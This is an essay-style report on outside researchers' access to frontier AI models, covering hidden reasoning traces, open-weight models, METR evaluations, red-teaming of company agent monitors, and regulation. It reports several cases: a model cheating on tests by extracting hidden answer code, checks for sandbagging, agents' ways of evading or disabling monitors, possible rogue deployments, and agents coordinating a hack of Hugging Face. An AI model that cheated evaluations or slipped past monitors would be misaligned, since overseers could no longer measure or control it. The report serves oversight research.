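Prices also reflect business decisions. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after releasing it. The cost of running the model could hardly have fallen that much so quickly unless OpenAI had found a far more efficient way to run it. Batch discounts are more clearly tied to cost, since a developer can process batches when demand is low.

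Anthropic's $500 monthly cap is a policy rather than a cost, because the customer would pay for any extra use. The cap may well prevent fraud, but it also prevents an honest new group with a $24,000 grant from spending more than $500 a month. Anthropic could fix this by verifying the group's identity and raising its cap before the study begins.

Other restrictions can make a cheap experiment very expensive. If researchers could edit the sentence at step 3 and keep the reasoning that followed, they could rerun only step 40, a hundred times for each version, for about $17 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. Because the API drops the later reasoning after an edit, they have to run thousands of full rollouts instead, which costs about $12,900. The two experiments measure slightly different things, but for a researcher who only wants to know how the sentence affects the final decision, nearly all of the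 extra cost comes from this restriction.

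## What open-weight models, special access and regulation restore

Researchers who need signals or controls that an API lacks can use an open-weight model, reach an agreement with a developer, or seek access through regulation. These options differ in what they restore, who gets access, and which models they cover. Open-weight models restore the most, but the results describe a different model from the one the researcher set out to study.

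### Running the model yourself

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and control every step of how it runs. They can read the full reasoning trace, get the probability of every token in the vocabulary, set the temperature, and write part of the trace themselves. They can also retrain the model or examine its internal computations, which no ordinary API allows. Other groups can repeat the work years later on the same files, even if the developer has stopped offering the model.

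In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) used many of these controls. They had 13 open models act as personal assistants with access to invented users' details, such as age and health conditions, and checked whether private details appeared in the traces and answers. They left out closed models partly because many hide the raw trace, and partly because a company's API might make undocumented changes to the input, output or sampling.

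| What Green and colleagues did | Ordinary access to the strongest closed models |
|---|---|
| Searched the traces for private details | Summaries only |
| Made models reason for a fixed number of tokens | Effort levels, with no fixed length |
| Turned reasoning off by writing a one-line trace for the model | Customers can't write reasoning tokens |
| Replaced private details in the trace before the model answered | Customers can't edit the trace |

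Raising the reasoning length from 175 to 1,050 tokens made three models' answers about 10 percentage points more private on average, but private details appeared in their traces about 12 points more often. A researcher who could see only the answers would have missed the added risk in the traces.

In the last experiment, the researchers stopped eight models between the trace and the answer and replaced the private details in the trace with placeholders. On average, answers became 3 points more private and 8 points less useful. Privacy didn't change for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B because, as a further test showed, they relied more on the details in the prompt than on those in the trace. Researchers can't get this direct evidence of what models rely on from a summary of the trace.

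Research on open-weight models can still take a lot of computing power. Green and colleagues did most of their work with single questions, because one part of an agent benchmark could take 18 hours on two high-end processors. The best open models are also far larger now. According to Maier (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, these take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors.

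Most university groups would therefore rent access to such a model, which means using an API again. Moonshot's API returns the reasoning trace. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, saved it to a file with one command, and the model costs the same per token as GPT-6.1 Sol. But a hosting company chooses which settings to offer and may alter the model, as the comparison of 31 services running Meta's Llama models showed. Unlike with a closed model, a researcher can check for such changes by renting processors for a few hours and running the published weights.

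### Three months behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how far open models trail closed ones by taking an open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and finding when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores even earlier with unreleased models.

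Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI, using its own capability index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at 4 months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the gap on private benchmarks is probably the better guide to unfamiliar tasks.

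A three-month gap would be small enough for many studies of what AI can do. But a small gap in capability is much weaker evidence that two models have similar propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Two models could each solve 60% of a set of coding tasks, while one admits failure on the rest and the other tampers with the tests. Developers shape these tendencies in the later stages of training, through the behaviour they reward and the requests they teach a model to refuse, and each company does this differently.

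METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI agents, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). When METR counted cheating as failure, though, Sol scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Anyone who used one of these closed models as a stand-in for the other because of their similar scores would have got the cheating rate wrong.

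Developers also deliberately change some abilities before they publish weights. Maier reports that Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working software exploits and reduced it. A model can therefore score close to the leading models on a general index but differ from them in the ability a safety researcher wants to test.

Open models are more useful for establishing that something can happen, and for checking methods. For example, a researcher could use Kimi K3.1 Pro to run the experiment that edits one sentence in a 40-step conversation, once with the later reasoning kept and once with it removed, and measure how much removing it distorts the result. Claude Fable 5.2 allows only the version with the reasoning removed, so the comparison would give some idea of how far to trust that version. The size of the distortion might not carry over, because Fable may rely on its earlier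 reasoning more or less than Kimi does.

### Evaluations with the traces included

Developers give a few organisations raw traces of their closed models. METR has published detailed accounts of such work, so readers can see what the traces added.

In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had to consider whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. A low score looks the same whether a model can't do a task or won't. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. Another model, GPT-5, screened 51 of them and flagged seven, all false alarms. Staff reviewed the other 30. METR found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging.

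The traces made METR more confident in its measurement, but METR still called the evidence weak. If the 81 transcripts had been a random sample and the reviewers had missed nothing, finding no cases would rule out only rates above about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. METR also relied on, but didn't verify, OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. A trace is much weaker evidence without that information, as Google's accidental penalty on its model's reasoning shows.

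The access was also rushed. METR received the final version of the model on 7 November, learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected it, and sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

Deeper access made more difference in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces, and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down.

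That conclusion depended partly on whether monitors could rely on the traces. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the team measured performance without reasoning on four benchmarks and received information about the models' architecture. The models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. METR says its deep access and broad analysis let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects.

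GPT-6 Astra has since solved much longer maths problems without written working, so the test needs repeating, but ordinary customers can't turn off that model's reasoning.

Even complete traces can leave a result uncertain. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the raw traces and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which it succeeds half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

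| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A researcher with ordinary access might have had the same problem, since much of the cheating was visible in the model's actions. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

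The traces help more with test awareness, but there too the evidence was ambiguous. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. According to Transformer, OpenAI cautioned that Sol may have noticed the tests less often or noticed them without writing it down.

### The price of access

METR's agreements have given developers varying control over what it publishes.

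| Subject of METR's work | What METR received | Developer's control over the published account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Raw traces for some runs | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Internal models at four companies, February to March 2026 | Raw traces and internal information | Companies could redact non-public information or withdraw silently, but couldn't veto the report |
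| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Raw traces and a "railfree" version | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Visible reasoning for 10 business days | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text |
| AI's effect on research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Non-public evidence | Anthropic could redact it, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

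METR says that it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review, and that the two had understood the review to be a check for confidential material. But it points out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat these evaluations as formal oversight.

Redaction can also make a conclusion impossible for others to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers at least know that this evidence is missing, and Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

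Some of the influence is informal. METR depends on good relationships with the companies, and it acknowledges sometimes leaving unflattering claims out of the four-company report when they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An ordinary customer who publishes a critical result from the public API doesn't have to preserve such a relationship, but has far less information.

METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background from METR's earlier work. It used its own tests as a supplement. Access by agreement can therefore give outside researchers a great deal of information that still comes from the developer.

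### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to the company's code, internal documentation and the monitoring model's instructions. They interviewed about a dozen staff and wrote a 61-page internal report. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site.

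The researchers estimated that 75 to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For the company's internal Codex coding agents, the figure was 99.2%. Reinforcement learning runs, in which a model trains by trial and error, weren't monitored when the test began. They also found several ways an agent could have avoided or defeated the monitor.

API requests could not have produced these findings, even if they returned full traces and log-probabilities for every public model. Customers don't have access to OpenAI's internal agents, and a model's replies can't show what share of the company's own traffic its monitor reads. Answering a question about the company's systems took code, documents and people willing to explain them.

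OpenAI redacted details of the most serious exploit. It says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked this. The work covered the July version of the system, so it can't show how well the current version performs.

Anthropic allowed a similar three-week test in March 2026. METR (2026) reports that the test uncovered several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. The researcher, playing a misbehaving model, could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming.

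On-site access can also be too short to answer the question. Three outside investigators went to OpenAI to study an incident in which its agents had coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was planned for two days on site but took six, as OpenAI invited the team back twice because of limitations in the data.

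### What the EU code promises evaluators

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. This chapter comes closest to a rule that would restore outsiders' access to reasoning traces.

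The chapter first covers evaluations that companies must run or commission. Evaluation teams should get adequate access to the model, which can include its traces, its raw outputs such as logits (the scores behind token probabilities), and a version with few safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time, twice as long as METR had to test Claude Mythos 5.1.

Independent outsiders must conduct some of these evaluations. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law blog, notes that this requirement remains despite earlier talk of removing it. A company can skip outside evaluation only if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any.

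A separate provision applies after release and matters more to researchers without a contract. Companies that sign the Code commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and its traces, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, which gives those evaluators a limited safe harbour. Except in unusual cases, they may not delay publication for more than 30 business days.

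In principle, this would solve many of the problems with hidden traces. A group that wanted to run the planted-hint test on a closed model could apply for access, read what the model wrote, and publish the result without asking the developer to approve its conclusions. But the company decides who qualifies and what number is "adequate", and the same exemption for similarly safe models applies. The access is also meant for studying systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI, so a researcher interested in political opinions or the variety of a model's stories has little claim to it.

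The Code doesn't require companies to give these evaluators log-probabilities or an editable conversation. A company could comply by showing them full traces through an API that still fixes the temperature and drops reasoning after an edit.

The Code is also voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but can do so in another way.

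The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Those experts could see more than any customer, but they would work on the Commission's questions.

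### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires published frameworks and incident reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Neither law gives researchers the right to test a model or read its reasoning.

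An Illinois law goes further and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditor gets access, but that won't help a university group with a question of its own.

SB 53 may help researchers indirectly, because it set up a body to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. If California funds the cluster, academics could use it to run open-weight models that are too large for their own machines.

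### Proposals for a research API

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed the access that published safety studies had used and interviewed researchers about what they needed. They found that insufficient access often limited the work, but that needs varied greatly between fields. They therefore recommended research APIs that give each project the minimum access its question requires, without handing over the model's weights.

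*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations, so auditors can search for failures more efficiently, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and study how it reaches an answer. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" information, such as training methods, data and the results of internal tests.

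Evidence since then supports both parts of the argument. METR needed OpenAI's account of its training to interpret the traces of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the monitoring test was almost entirely about information outside the model. Ordinary access has also narrowed since 2024. But researchers don't need a model's weights to run the planted-hint test, and demanding full white-box access could easily delay the smaller change that would make that study possible.

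Developers could make that smaller change by offering a research endpoint, a separate address on their API with its own permissions. It would run the same model as the public API but let approved accounts request extra signals and settings. Developers already do something close to this, since METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw traces through an API. Other researchers mainly lack a way to apply for such access on published terms. Free credits don't provide it, because they only pay for more requests to the ordinary endpoint.

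### Security objections and possible safeguards

Developers have serious reasons to limit this access. Someone could use raw traces for distillation, and a version without safeguards could help with an attack. Each approved researcher also adds an account or laptop that a thief could target. Limiting the number of traces reduces the risk of distillation but doesn't remove it. The makers of s1-32B, one of the models in Green and colleagues' study, greatly improved an existing open model's maths by training it on only 1,000 traces from a Gemini model. A rival that already has a strong reasoning model would probably gain less from so few traces.

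Casper and co-authors suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards. Auditors can work through an interface that never releases the weights, visit a secure site, or sign agreements with penalties for misuse. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI combined several of these, with company devices, an escort and redactions. These arrangements protect secrets well, but they are slow and suit only a few visitors at a time.

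Many studies wouldn't need the trace to leave the developer's server. Young's main result was a table of four counts, sorted by whether the trace and the answer each mentioned a hint. A developer could run a researcher's search program over the hidden traces and return only the four counts, which would be useless for distillation. The researcher would have to trust the developer to run the program faithfully, and couldn't look for behaviour that nobody had thought to search for. An occasional on-site check of a few hundred traces would help with both problems.

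Providers could restore some controls without showing anyone a reasoning trace. Anthropic could let approved accounts edit an earlier message on Claude Fable 5.2 and keep the encrypted reasoning that follows. Researchers still couldn't read the reasoning, but they could run the one-sentence experiment by repeating only its last step. Anthropic would need to know who the researchers were and watch for attempts to extract the trace, but it already accepts some risk of extraction from older accounts on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.
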